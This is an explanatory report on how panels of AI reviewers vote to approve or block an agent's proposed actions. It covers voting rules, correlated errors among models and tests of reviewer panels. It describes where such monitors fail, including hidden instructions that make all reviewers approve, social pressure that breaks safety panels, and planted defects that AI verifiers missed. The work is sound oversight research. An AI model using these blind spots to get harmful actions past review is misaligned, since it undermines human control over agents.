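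Measured gains from weighting have been much smaller. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that weighting six AI judges' verdicts raised accuracy from 80% to 82% on whether a passage answers a question, from 69% to 72% on toxic comments and from 60% to 61% on faulty summaries. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, weighting judges by their accuracy added 0.2 percentage points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Both studies measured plain accuracy, which counts the two kinds of mistake equally, and the judges' errors were correlated. The results are therefore weak evidence about how much weighting would help a panel in which one reviewer is ten times better at catching harm.

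Weights also require someone to estimate each reviewer's error rates, and estimates from small samples can be dangerous. Suppose a reviewer catches all 20 harmful actions in a trial. Its estimated false approval rate is zero, so the formula gives its approval infinite weight, and that approval would override every block. Yet a reviewer that really approves 10% of harmful actions has about a 12% chance of catching all 20. Berend and Kontorovich prove that no rule based on estimated accuracies is best for every possible set of true accuracies. For small samples, they analyse a weight equal to the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight is always finite, but it can't take full advantage of one outstanding reviewer.

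### Stopping at the decisive vote

How many reviews a panel saves by voting in turn and stopping early depends heavily on the rule. These are the expected numbers of reviews per action for the example's panel of three:

| | Harmless action | Harmful action | Average with 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity rule | 2.85 | 1.11 | 2.84 |
| Majority rule | 2.10 | 2.18 | 2.10 |
| Any-approver rule | 1.05 | 2.71 | 1.07 |

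Reviewing in turn saves 64% of the reviews under the any-approver rule, 30% under majority and about 5% under unanimity. Unanimity saves so little because nearly all actions are harmless, and most harmless actions go through all three reviews. Sah and Stiglitz note that reviewing in turn also takes longer, and that the delay is worst where every level must approve. If each review takes ten seconds, an action that passes a unanimous panel waits thirty seconds instead of ten. Reviewers on a unanimous panel might as well vote at the same time, unless reviews are expensive and the delay matters little.

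Larger panels leave more room to skip calls under majority-type rules. In *From Discovery to Decision*, Li and Li (2026) asked a language model the same question up to 16 times and took the most common answer. Stopping as soon as no remaining call could change the winner cut the number of calls by 28–30% without changing any final answer.

The order in which reviewers are consulted also affects the cost. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews the theory for independent checks with different prices. Under unanimity, the cheapest order starts with the reviewer that has the lowest price divided by its chance of blocking. Under the any-approver rule, the price is divided by the chance of approving instead. Suppose one reviewer costs 1 cent and blocks 6% of actions, and another costs 10 cents and blocks 20%. A unanimous panel should consult the 1-cent reviewer first, for an average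 of 10.4 cents per action instead of 10.8. For a general k-of-n rule, the best next reviewer is among both the first $k$ in the unanimity order and the first $n-k+1$ in the any-approver order.

A riskier method stops collecting votes when the evidence is strong enough, even though later votes could still reverse the verdict. The statistician Abraham Wald developed such a method in the 1940s. It relies on estimated likelihoods, which are not needed if voting stops only when the verdict is certain. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) applies Wald's method to language models that debate a question in rounds. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it cut costs by a factor of 3.7 with a small loss of accuracy. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the estimated likelihoods were unreliable and costs rose by a factor of 2.1.

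### When the numbers are guesses

Companies seldom know their cost ratio or what share of an agent's proposals is harmful. A rough guess can be enough, because each rule is the best choice over a wide range of values. In the running example, each boundary is 171 times the one before it, so a tenfold error can shift the choice by at most one rule. Someone who knows only that 1% of actions are harmful and that the cost ratio lies between 1,000 and 50,000 can settle on unanimity for three reviewers.

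A tenfold error in estimating the cost ratio can still multiply the loss by about seven at worst, if it leads the company to choose unanimity over majority or the reverse. If the true ratio is 100 and the company believes it is 1,000, it chooses unanimity and loses the equivalent of 142 false blocks per 1,000 actions, when majority would have lost 35. If the true ratio is 1,000 and the company believes it is 100, it chooses majority and loses 287 instead of 151. The increase is smaller when the true ratio is close to the boundary between the two rules. With a true ratio of 400 and a guess of 4,000, the company loses 145 instead of 119.

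Getting the share of harmful actions wrong by a factor of ten has nearly the same effect, because the bar depends almost entirely on the product of the two numbers. An overestimate of one can cancel an underestimate of the other. If both numbers are too high or both too low by a factor of ten, the bar is off by a factor of about 100. That is still less than the width of one band, but it will usually be enough to change the rule.

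Misestimating the reviewers' error rates matters most at high cost ratios, where the calculation cubes the false approval rate. If each reviewer approves 20% of harmful actions instead of the estimated 10%, unanimity becomes better than majority at a cost ratio of 140 instead of 496, and three approvals stop justifying action above a ratio of about 10,600 instead of 84,900.

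## What happens when reviewers share the same mistakes?

The calculations so far have assumed that reviewers err independently. But AI models usually have *correlated errors*, which means they make mistakes on the same cases more often than independent reviewers would.

The correlation coefficient $r$ measures how strongly two reviewers' errors coincide. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the reviewers always err together. When each reviewer errs with probability $p$, both err on the same case with probability

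$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

If reviewers A and B each wrongly approve 10% of harmful actions, both wrongly approve the same action 1% of the time when their errors are independent and 4.6% of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.4. At that correlation, B wrongly approves 46% of the harmful actions that A wrongly approves, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

### Why mistakes coincide

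Some cases are hard for everyone, as software engineers learned decades ago. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes how Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that different people had written independently to one specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theory explained why programs with no code in common can still fail on the same difficult inputs.

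Language models also learn from much the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from picking among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

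*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning as causes. These figures exaggerate the models' similarity because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

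A shared prompt may also lead reviewers to make the same mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a single model call and an agent with tools looked for errors in astrophysics papers using the same structured prompt. Their detections correlated at 0.48, near the top of the range of 0.2 to 0.54 for all pairs of systems. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) made ten judges by giving each of five open models two styles of prompt. On their main dataset, errors were as strongly correlated between judges with different prompt styles as between judges with the same style. Giving each reviewer its own prompt may therefore do little to reduce shared mistakes.

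Even very different reviewers can make the same mistake when they all lack the same context. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a check that computed counts from a satellite catalogue in two ways, with different programming languages and data structures. The two methods agreed on seven published counts, but three were wrong, one by more than fourfold, because both methods relied on the same misreading of the catalogue's status codes. Likewise, if the company wrongly tells all three reviewers that a table holds only archived records, all three may approve the deletion.

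*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out that votes are independent once the analysis accounts for every common cause. But the reviewers' accuracy then varies with the situation and can fall below one half. For example, reviewers may each be wrong most of the time about tables that the company has misdescribed, and adding reviewers then makes a wrong majority more likely. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites a related result by Dietrich and List that when voters rely on a few imperfect sources, adding voters can't make the group more reliable than those sources.

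### How many votes a panel is worth

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for people who tend to answer alike, and it applies equally well to reviewers. Suppose $n$ reviewers each err with probability $p$, and $r$ is the average correlation between their errors. The share of reviewers who are wrong varies from case to case, with variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr].$$

For independent reviewers, the bracket equals 1. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent reviewers that would give the same variance:

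$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Three reviewers with a correlation of 0.4 provide as much information as 1.67 independent votes, and thirty provide as much as 2.38. As the panel grows, this effective number of votes approaches a ceiling of $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation, which is 2.5 here. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number doesn't predict a majority's accuracy, and that the panel couldn't simply be replaced with that many independent judges. Error rates also depend on the voting rule.

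### Nine judges worth two votes

Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applied this formula to nine models from seven families: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In two of its three datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the task is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. Each dataset supplied 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people, and the most common label counted as the right answer.

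Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority would have been with independent votes. The simulation kept each judge's pattern of mistakes on easy, medium and hard items, with difficulty measured by how much people disagreed on an item.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of errors | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective votes, out of 9 | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Majority accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
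| Actual majority accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Shortfall, in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

On SNLI and AlphaNLI, the best single judge beat the panel of nine. On MNLI, the first five judges provided 1.96 of the panel's 2.18 effective votes, and dropping any one of six of the nine judges made the majority vote slightly more accurate.

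Complete agreement was also much weaker evidence than it appeared. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges who all agreed would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Choosing models from different companies helped little. Errors correlated at 0.44 between the two OpenAI models, but at 0.60 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt for all nine judges, reversing the order of the answers or adding randomness left the panel at about 2.2 effective votes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the figure to 1.94.

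Some of these shared mistakes are debatable. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, but on 22 of those, no answer had the support of half the human annotators. Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the correlation, because the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. The tests involved classifying sentences, so the correlation may be higher or lower when models review an agent's actions.

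Newer models are more accurate but share more of their remaining errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, whereas three independent judges with 92% accuracy would have reached about 98%.

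### Shared votes in the running example

A simple model shows how correlation affects each voting rule. Suppose 40% of the time a common cause makes all three reviewers cast the same vote, and this shared vote is as reliable as any single reviewer's. The rest of the time they vote independently. Each reviewer's error rates stay the same, and the correlation between any two reviewers is 0.4.

Under unanimity, the panel approves a harmful action with probability 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 0.1%, or 4.1%. The same calculation gives the other entries.

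| | False approvals, independent | False approvals, shared | False blocks, independent | False blocks, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity rule | 0.1% | 4.1% | 14.3% | 10.6% |
| Majority rule | 2.8% | 5.7% | 0.73% | 2.4% |
| Any-approver rule | 27.1% | 20.3% | 0.0125% | 2.0% |

Every figure moves towards the single reviewer's 10% or 5%. Sharing mistakes therefore hurts where a rule was better than one reviewer and helps where it was worse. The any-approver rule lets through fewer harmful actions than before, and unanimity blocks fewer harmless ones. False approvals increase most, proportionally, under unanimity, which now lets through 41 times as many harmful actions.

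Adding more reviewers of the same sort can't fix this, because the shared vote alone lets through 4% of harmful actions. A unanimous panel of nine would lower the false approval rate from 4.1% to 4.0%, but it would block 24% of harmless actions.

With 1% of actions harmful, unanimity still becomes better than majority at a cost ratio of about 496. The two rules give different decisions only when exactly two reviewers approve, and in this model reviewers can split only when they vote independently. Shared mistakes therefore make split votes rarer but don't change how informative each one is, so the ratio stays the same.

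Three approvals, by contrast, are far less reassuring. Among actions that all three reviewers approve, the number of harmless ones for each harmful one falls from about 84,900 to about 2,180, so even unanimous approval doesn't justify acting when the cost ratio is above 2,180. The database deletion has a cost ratio of 5,000. If the reviewers share votes this often, the company shouldn't delete the database based on their approval alone, even if C withdraws its objection.

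When reviewers share mistakes, the any-approver rule is best only in a narrow range of cost ratios, between about 2.5 and 2.9. All three reviewers may block because of the same mistake, so below that range it is better to approve everything.

### The same correlation can hide different patterns

These results depend on how the reviewers share mistakes, which can differ even when the correlation is the same. In an older model from voting theory, each voter may copy an "opinion leader". *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if each voter independently copies an equally competent leader with probability $\pi$, the correlation between two votes is $\pi^2$, because the leader links two voters only when both copy. A correlation of 0.4 therefore requires a copying probability of about 63%.

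Reviewers may also share mistakes without copying each other, because some harmful actions are much more deceptive than others. The next table compares these patterns for the running example. In the last row, the probability that a reviewer approves varies smoothly between actions, following a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1.

| How reviewers share mistakes | False approvals, unanimity | False approvals, majority | Unanimity overtakes majority at | Three approvals stop being enough at |
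|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1% | 2.8% | 496 | 84,900 |
| All cast one shared vote, 40% of the time | 4.1% | 5.7% | 496 | 2,180 |
| Each separately copies a leader, 63% of the time | 3.0% | 7.8% | 129 | 2,970 |
| Difficulty varies between actions | 2.8% | 8.1% | 110 | 3,160 |

The last three rows all have a correlation of 0.4. All three show the fall from 84,900 to a few thousand, but the boundary is still at 496 only in the all-or-nothing model. If difficulty varies, two reviewers are often wrong together while the third objects, so two approvals are weaker evidence and unanimity becomes worthwhile much sooner.

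Ghanem and Al-Bander consider large panels of reviewers who each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of 0.44 between their misses. If the cause is a shared failure, nine reviewers will all miss the same 4.6% of faults, and adding more reviewers doesn't help. If difficulty instead varies smoothly, all nine miss only 0.94%, and the figure keeps falling with more reviewers. The 4.6% is the worst case that fits the correlation. Finding out which pattern is closer to the truth requires testing three or more reviewers at a time.

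Kohli's data allow a rough check. Given the judges' average error rate of 32% and correlation of 0.39, the shared-vote model predicts that all nine would be wrong on about 127 of the 1,000 MNLI items. A model in which difficulty varies smoothly across items predicts about 47, and the actual number was 51. Difficulty here means difficulty for the AI judges, which may not match how much people disagree. If reviewers of agents' actions behave similarly, a company should switch to unanimity at a cost ratio nearer 110 than 496.

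### When complete agreement is a warning

The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Jewish law, tried capital cases before 23 or more judges. Under a rule in the Talmud, the court acquitted the accused if every judge voted to convict. The Talmud explains that the court must postpone sentence in the hope of finding new points for the defence, and judges who voted unanimously to convict had evidently found none.

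*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives a statistical argument for such caution, often called the *paradox of unanimity*. In its police line-up example, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. There is also a 1% chance that the line-up is rigged or badly designed, in which case 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. If half of all suspects are guilty, confidence in guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses and then falls. Many witnesses at a sound line-up would be unlikely to all agree, so continued agreement makes a faulty line-up the better explanation.

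Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, applies similar reasoning to a court that someone may have captured. The same formula works for reviewers. Suppose that with probability $\lambda$ something makes every reviewer approve whether or not the action is harmful, such as a hidden instruction in the text they all read. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ again as the approval rates of independent reviewers for harmless and harmful actions, the likelihood ratio of $n$ approvals out of $n$ is

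$$\frac{(1-\lambda)\,p_1^{\,n}+\lambda}{(1-\lambda)\,p_2^{\,n}+\lambda}.$$

For the three reviewers in the running example, a 1% failure rate reduces this ratio from 857 to 78. Two approvals and one block keep their ratio of 5.0, because the failure never produces an objection. Unanimous approval becomes weaker evidence than approval with one dissent only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 17.5%. With five reviewers the threshold is about 0.17%, and with nine it is roughly one in six million. In a large panel, unanimous approval can therefore be the weaker evidence even if hidden failures are extremely rare.

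The inference needs several conditions, and AI panels often don't meet them:

- The common cause must be unrelated to the truth. In the shared-vote model above, the shared vote was as accurate as one reviewer, so three approvals remained stronger evidence than two. Dewan notes that the same applies when people copy early voters who were themselves responding to evidence.
- The failure must push towards the verdict in question. If shared mistakes mostly lead reviewers to block, unanimous approval isn't suspicious.
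- Honest agreement must be rare. Independent reviewers in the running example approve 86% of harmless actions unanimously, so treating every such vote as a warning would raise alarms all day.

Gunn and colleagues also show that if the votes still depend a little on the truth after a failure, confidence falls at first but recovers as more votes arrive.

In Kohli's study, unanimity was the best sign of a correct answer, though a far weaker one than it would be if the reviewers' errors were independent. On MNLI, answers backed by all nine votes were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 78.7% for those with one dissent. A sensible use of the paradox is to look for a common cause, or escalate the case, when a large panel agrees completely on a high-stakes action that ought to divide it. It would be much harder to defend letting an action through *because* someone objected.

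### What helps

A simple count treats copies of one opinion as separate opinions. Balasubramanian and colleagues replace the count with an *Ising model*, which physicists originally used to describe magnets whose atoms tend to line up with one another. In their version, each pair of reviewers has a coupling, a number that is positive if the two vote alike more often than their separate habits would produce. An algorithm estimates the couplings from past votes and doesn't need to know the right answers. The model then gives a set of votes the score

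$$b_0 + \sum_j a_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk} J_j J_k,$$

where $J_j$ is 1 if reviewer $j$ approves and 0 if it blocks. This score is the logarithm of the odds that the action is harmless, so a company with cost ratio $C$ should require at least $\ln C$. The first sum is an ordinary weighted vote. The second corrects for pairs. If A and B are especially prone to approve harmful actions together, $b_{AB}$ is negative, and their joint approval counts for less than their separate weights suggest. If the couplings are the same for harmless and harmful actions, the second sum disappears, but the correlations still affect the estimated weights.

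Balasubramanian and colleagues compared these methods on the same three tasks as their weighted votes, this time with ten AI judges instead of six.

| Accuracy | Plain majority | Weighted vote | Ising, same couplings | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxic comments | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Correct summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

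The better Ising model removed about a third of the errors made by majority voting on toxic comments and more than half on the other two tasks. Ordinary weighting achieved most of the improvement on summaries, where plain majority voting was barely better than guessing.

Kohli was much less successful with other methods. Two of them closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the prediction for independent judges. One weighted judges by their accuracy, and the other, the Dawid–Skene method, estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. A third method, which took correlations into account when setting the weights, closed 20.6% of the gap on a test of choosing the better of two answers but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

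Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the pattern of agreement among judges can itself reveal the answer. In their example, each judge votes yes half the time whether the correct answer is yes or no, so a single vote carries no information. If the judges tend to agree when one answer is correct but not when the other is, a large panel's votes can still distinguish the two cases almost perfectly. Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from a panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges is therefore too strong as a general claim. Nobody has tried the Ising model on Kohli's data, so it is unknown whether real judges' votes contain enough of this information.

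Hossain and colleagues tested two other corrections for dependence, both filters that use shared errors to decide which of a panel's verdicts to keep. Across eight sets of factual claims, neither filter was more precise overall than a plain majority vote.

These corrections are harder to learn when harm is rare. Balasubramanian and colleagues used between 1,000 and 3,000 past cases to fit the models in the table. If only 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, 3,000 cases include about 30 harmful ones. Ten reviewers form 45 pairs, so the version with separate couplings would require estimating 45 couplings for harmful actions from about 30 examples.

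Changing which models are on the panel may help more than changing how their verdicts are combined. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open models. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83. But the small models also made more errors, and the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

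An additional reviewer helps most if it is accurate and makes different mistakes from the others. Suppose the three reviewers share votes 40% of the time and the company adds a fourth, still requiring unanimity. If the fourth also shares those votes, the false approval rate only falls from 4.06% to 4.01%. If it is just as accurate but errs independently of the others, the rate falls to 0.41%, and unanimous approval justifies acting up to a cost ratio of about 20,700, which is enough for the database deletion. The fourth reviewer doesn't have to be a language model. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), two AI verifiers each accepted all 24 evidence files that contained a planted defect, so no rule for combining their votes could have stopped any of them. A simple rule-based checker, written for those kinds of defect, rejected all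 24.

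## What have tests of AI review panels found?

In almost all tests of AI panels, the reviewers judge answers, such as feedback for students, database queries or computer programs, and few tests compare voting rules on the same votes. The closest match to the database deletion is in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), where AI reviewers judged 1,119 proposed agent actions, but it reports results for only one rule, under which any reviewer can block an action. Tests on answers can still show how lenient AI reviewers are and how far a voting rule can make up for that leniency.

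### Lenient judges and the minority veto

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to check feedback that AI systems had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the systems, about 6,000 items. Of these, 453 were invalid because they gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't there.

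Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the least valid feedback (83.8%). Overall accuracy again hardly reflects the judges' leniency, because about 92% of the feedback was valid.

A majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues then tried a *minority veto*, which rejects an item if at least four judges reject it. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. If every judge votes, the veto is the same as requiring at least 11 approvals.

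The veto would have helped far more if the judges had been independent. With each judge catching 25% of invalid items, a majority would then have caught about 4% and the veto about 48%. Both actual catch rates were much closer to a single judge's, as one would expect from judges that miss many of the same items.

Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate each system's precision, meaning the share of its feedback that is valid. The worst single judge's estimates were off by up to 17.6 percentage points, compared with up to 4.8 for a majority and 2.8 for the veto. But a panel can estimate precision well while misjudging many items. The veto panel accepted roughly 310 invalid items and rejected roughly 250 valid ones, and these mistakes nearly cancel in the total. Mistakes don't cancel when a panel reviews actions, because blocking a harmless backup does not restore a deleted database.

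A statistical correction based on estimates of each judge's error rates reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. It corrects the total without identifying the bad items, so it can't screen individual actions. The veto threshold of four came from the same labelled feedback that produced these results, so the veto might perform worse on new feedback.

### When votes go missing

About 9.7% of the judgments were unusable, for example because a model left out a field or its reply didn't match the feedback item. The panel of 14 was therefore missing more than one vote per item on average. The majority rule required eight acceptances, so a missing vote had the same effect as a rejection. The rule's largest error in estimated precision was 14.8 points, which fell to 4.8 after Jain and colleagues repaired many of the broken replies and left 3.5% of judgments missing. The veto counts rejections, so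 missing votes hardly affected it.

If the rule instead requires 11 acceptances, a missing vote counts against an item. Jain and colleagues found that a similar rule, requiring ten acceptances, did slightly worse than the veto.

That ranking depends on what the panel is judging. Most of the feedback was valid, so accepting an item despite missing votes was usually right. A panel that guards a database should instead count approvals and ask the reviewer again when a vote is missing, because an attacker may be able to make reviewers crash.

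### Unanimous panels of different sizes

Ullah and Serwadda chose unanimity from the start, partly because a majority can amplify a bias that its members share. Six open models each wrote one query for each of 82 questions about an online shop's database, for a total of 492. The same six models then judged the queries in all 63 possible panels of one to six members. A query counted as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written query on ten test databases.

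The best single judges approved correct queries at a rate just under 40 percentage points higher than incorrect ones. The best pairs and trios did slightly better. They approved nearly all correct queries, but some still approved almost 60% of incorrect ones. Panels of four or five approved few incorrect queries, but they also approved noticeably fewer correct ones.

Panel membership mattered as much as size. Panels with OpenAI's two open models were often among the best of their size, while panels with weaker coders tended to be near the bottom. Results also depended on which model wrote the query. OpenAI's larger open model, judging alone, separated Code Llama's correct queries from its incorrect ones by more than 80 points, while Code Llama couldn't separate them at all. A company whose agent runs on one model should therefore test its panel on that model's proposals. Ullah and Serwadda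 tested only unanimity, so their results can't show whether a majority rule would have done better.

### All three rules on the same votes

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* comes closer to a direct comparison. It used AI classifiers to label 1,761 speakers at city council meetings as officials or members of the public. A majority vote of three classifiers struck the best balance between applying the "public" label reliably and finding most of the public speakers, with an F1 score, which combines those two aims, of 0.832. But the best pair did almost as well, scoring 0.831 under the rule that accepts a "public" label from either classifier.

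The comparison changes both the rule and the number of classifiers, because the strict and lenient rules used two classifiers while the majority rule used three. The published figures are still enough to calculate how each rule would have done with all three. All three classifiers were the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different context. Labelling someone a member of the public counts as an approval here.

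| Votes needed for the "public" label | Officials wrongly given it | Members of the public who don't get it |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.4% | 37.7% |
| Two of three | 5.9% | 22.3% |
| Any one | 15.6% | 13.3% |

Moving from a majority to unanimity would prevent 37 wrong labels and lose 107 correct ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong label is at least 2.9 times as bad as a missed speaker. The any-approver rule would be best if a wrong label were less than about 0.6 times as bad. The majority rule is therefore best only when the ratio is between about 0.6 and 2.9, a fivefold range. In the running example, where the reviewers were more accurate and erred independently, the range was 171-fold. With real reviewers, a rough guess at the ratio may often lead to the wrong rule.

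*PPTBench* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can rebuild slides, also applied all three rules to the same votes, which came from judging each of one model's 2,500 results in three rounds. The any-approver rule (one pass) accepted 76% of the results, majority (two passes) 72% and unanimity (three passes) 66%. The rounds disagreed on only 258 results. The figures show how much the choice of rule changes the acceptance rate, but they can't show which rule is most accurate without a separate check of which results were good.

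Two studies of security flaws in code suggest that the best rule depends on the task and the reviewers. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) varied the share of models that had to agree from 30% to 80%. Higher thresholds generally helped when the models were checking whether a patch had fixed a flaw, but slightly reduced accuracy when they were looking for flaws. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) combined three models that read the same code in different forms. A two-of-three majority did about 2% better than the model that read the raw code. Accepting an alarm either from that model alone or from the other two together did about 5% better than that model.

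### Panels against their best member

A panel costs more than one reviewer, so it should at least beat its best member. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *SLMJury* with 16 small models that judged whether answers to mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions were correct. They formed all ten possible panels of three from the five most accurate judges. Under majority rule, the panels were right 88.8% to 89.6% of the time. The best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time.

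The best panel's lead was 0.06 percentage points, or about 39 of 64,824 judgments, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The panel probably gained so little because its judges shared mistakes, as did Kohli's nine judges, who had only about two effective votes. The judges on these panels also saw the correct answer, which a reviewer of proposed actions doesn't have. Laddha and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the panels might still have differed from Phi-4 in how many wrong answers they approved.

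Letting the judges debate made them less accurate. Three judges gave verdicts, criticised one another's reasoning and revised their verdicts over up to five rounds. The best debate was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the same model judging alone. The best debate among different models reached 84.5%, 3.3 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a confident wrong verdict can lead a judge that was right to change its answer. Wrong messages from peers can also cause false blocks. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) reports that such messages raised a six-reviewer majority's false-alarm rate from 21.6% to 100%.

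A majority can also overrule the one reviewer that noticed a problem. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), three judges decided whether evidence supported a claim, contradicted it or did both. In 27 cases, the panel chose a side even though the evidence was mixed. In 13 of those cases, one judge had declined to take a side, so requiring unanimity would have stopped the verdict. The other 14 verdicts were unanimous, and no voting rule could have stopped them.

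Asking one model repeatedly is cheaper than assembling a panel, but it corrects only occasional mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had one of OpenAI's open models check the work of coding agents nine times against a list of criteria. The model was usually wrong on about a fifth of the criteria. On those, a single check was right 10.5% of the time, while the majority verdict was right 6.5% of the time with three checks and 2.4% with seven.

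### Adding a test result to the vote

A reviewer that runs the code may notice problems that models miss when they only read it. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven AI judges vote on 3,241 programs that other models had written. The majority was right 82.4% of the time. Shu then replaced one judge, picked at random, with the result of running the first fifth of each program's tests.

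Under majority rule, replacing one of seven votes can change the outcome only if the vote is 4 to 3, as it was for 525 programs. The replacement raised accuracy on those programs by 11.2 percentage points and did not change it on the rest, so overall accuracy rose only to 84.3%. Of the original majority's 569 mistakes, 370 had wider margins, so no single replacement could have corrected them. On a set of harder programming problems, the gain on 4–3 votes was larger, at 23.3 points.

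Always replacing a judge on the winning side raised overall accuracy to 85.6%. But the best single judge (87.2%) and the partial test (87.6%) were each more accurate alone than any version of the panel. The test had an advantage because a program counted as correct if it passed the full set of tests, so a partial run could miss bugs but never reject a correct program.

Accuracy is again a poor guide for someone who mainly wants to avoid false approvals. Shu's figures imply that the partial test caught about 37% of the wrong programs. A majority vote of the judges caught about 58%, but it also rejected about 12% of the correct ones. The judges were often too strict as well as too lenient, and one rejected more than half of all programs when only about a fifth were wrong.

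Giving the test a veto would avoid the 4–3 limit, because a failed test could then block a wrong program even if all seven judges had approved it. Yang measured the value of such a veto for actions.

### Panels that review actions

Yang's five reviewers read a proposed action, such as a shell command, and could allow it, allow it with a warning, block it or send it to a person. Blocking was the right verdict for 560 of the 1,119 actions. Four reviewers were language models (GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), and the fifth was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for dangerous patterns in the text.

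Yang scored only the unanimity rule, but the published counts for the three Claude models are enough to calculate results for the majority and any-approver rules. The table gives the number of harmful actions approved out of 560. Cases sent to a person count as stopped.

| | Actual false approvals | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity rule | 26 (4.6%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Majority rule | 69 (12.3%) | 24 (4.3%) |
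| Any-approver rule | 118 (21.1%) | 188 (33.5%) |

Judging alone, Haiku and Opus each approved 59 of the harmful actions, and Sonnet approved 95. Majority rule let through more of them than Haiku or Opus did alone. Unanimity let through less than half as many as Haiku or Opus, but 26 times as many as it would have if the reviewers' errors had been independent.

The choice of reviewers and task can matter more than the rule. Majority panels approved about 12% of harmful actions here, about 42% of wrong programs in Shu's study and about 81% of invalid feedback in Jain and colleagues' study. The tasks and models differ too much to rank the panels, but these rates vary far more than the rates for unanimity and the any-approver rule in the table. A company can't assume that a rule will perform the same way with its own reviewers as it did in someone else's test.

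The fixed rules made different mistakes from the models. Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, compared with 1.1% if their errors had been independent. The fixed rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of the models both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. Using models from different companies didn't reduce the overlap in this way. A DeepSeek model that Yang added later shared mistakes with GPT-5.5 and the Claude models about as much as the Claude models did with each other.

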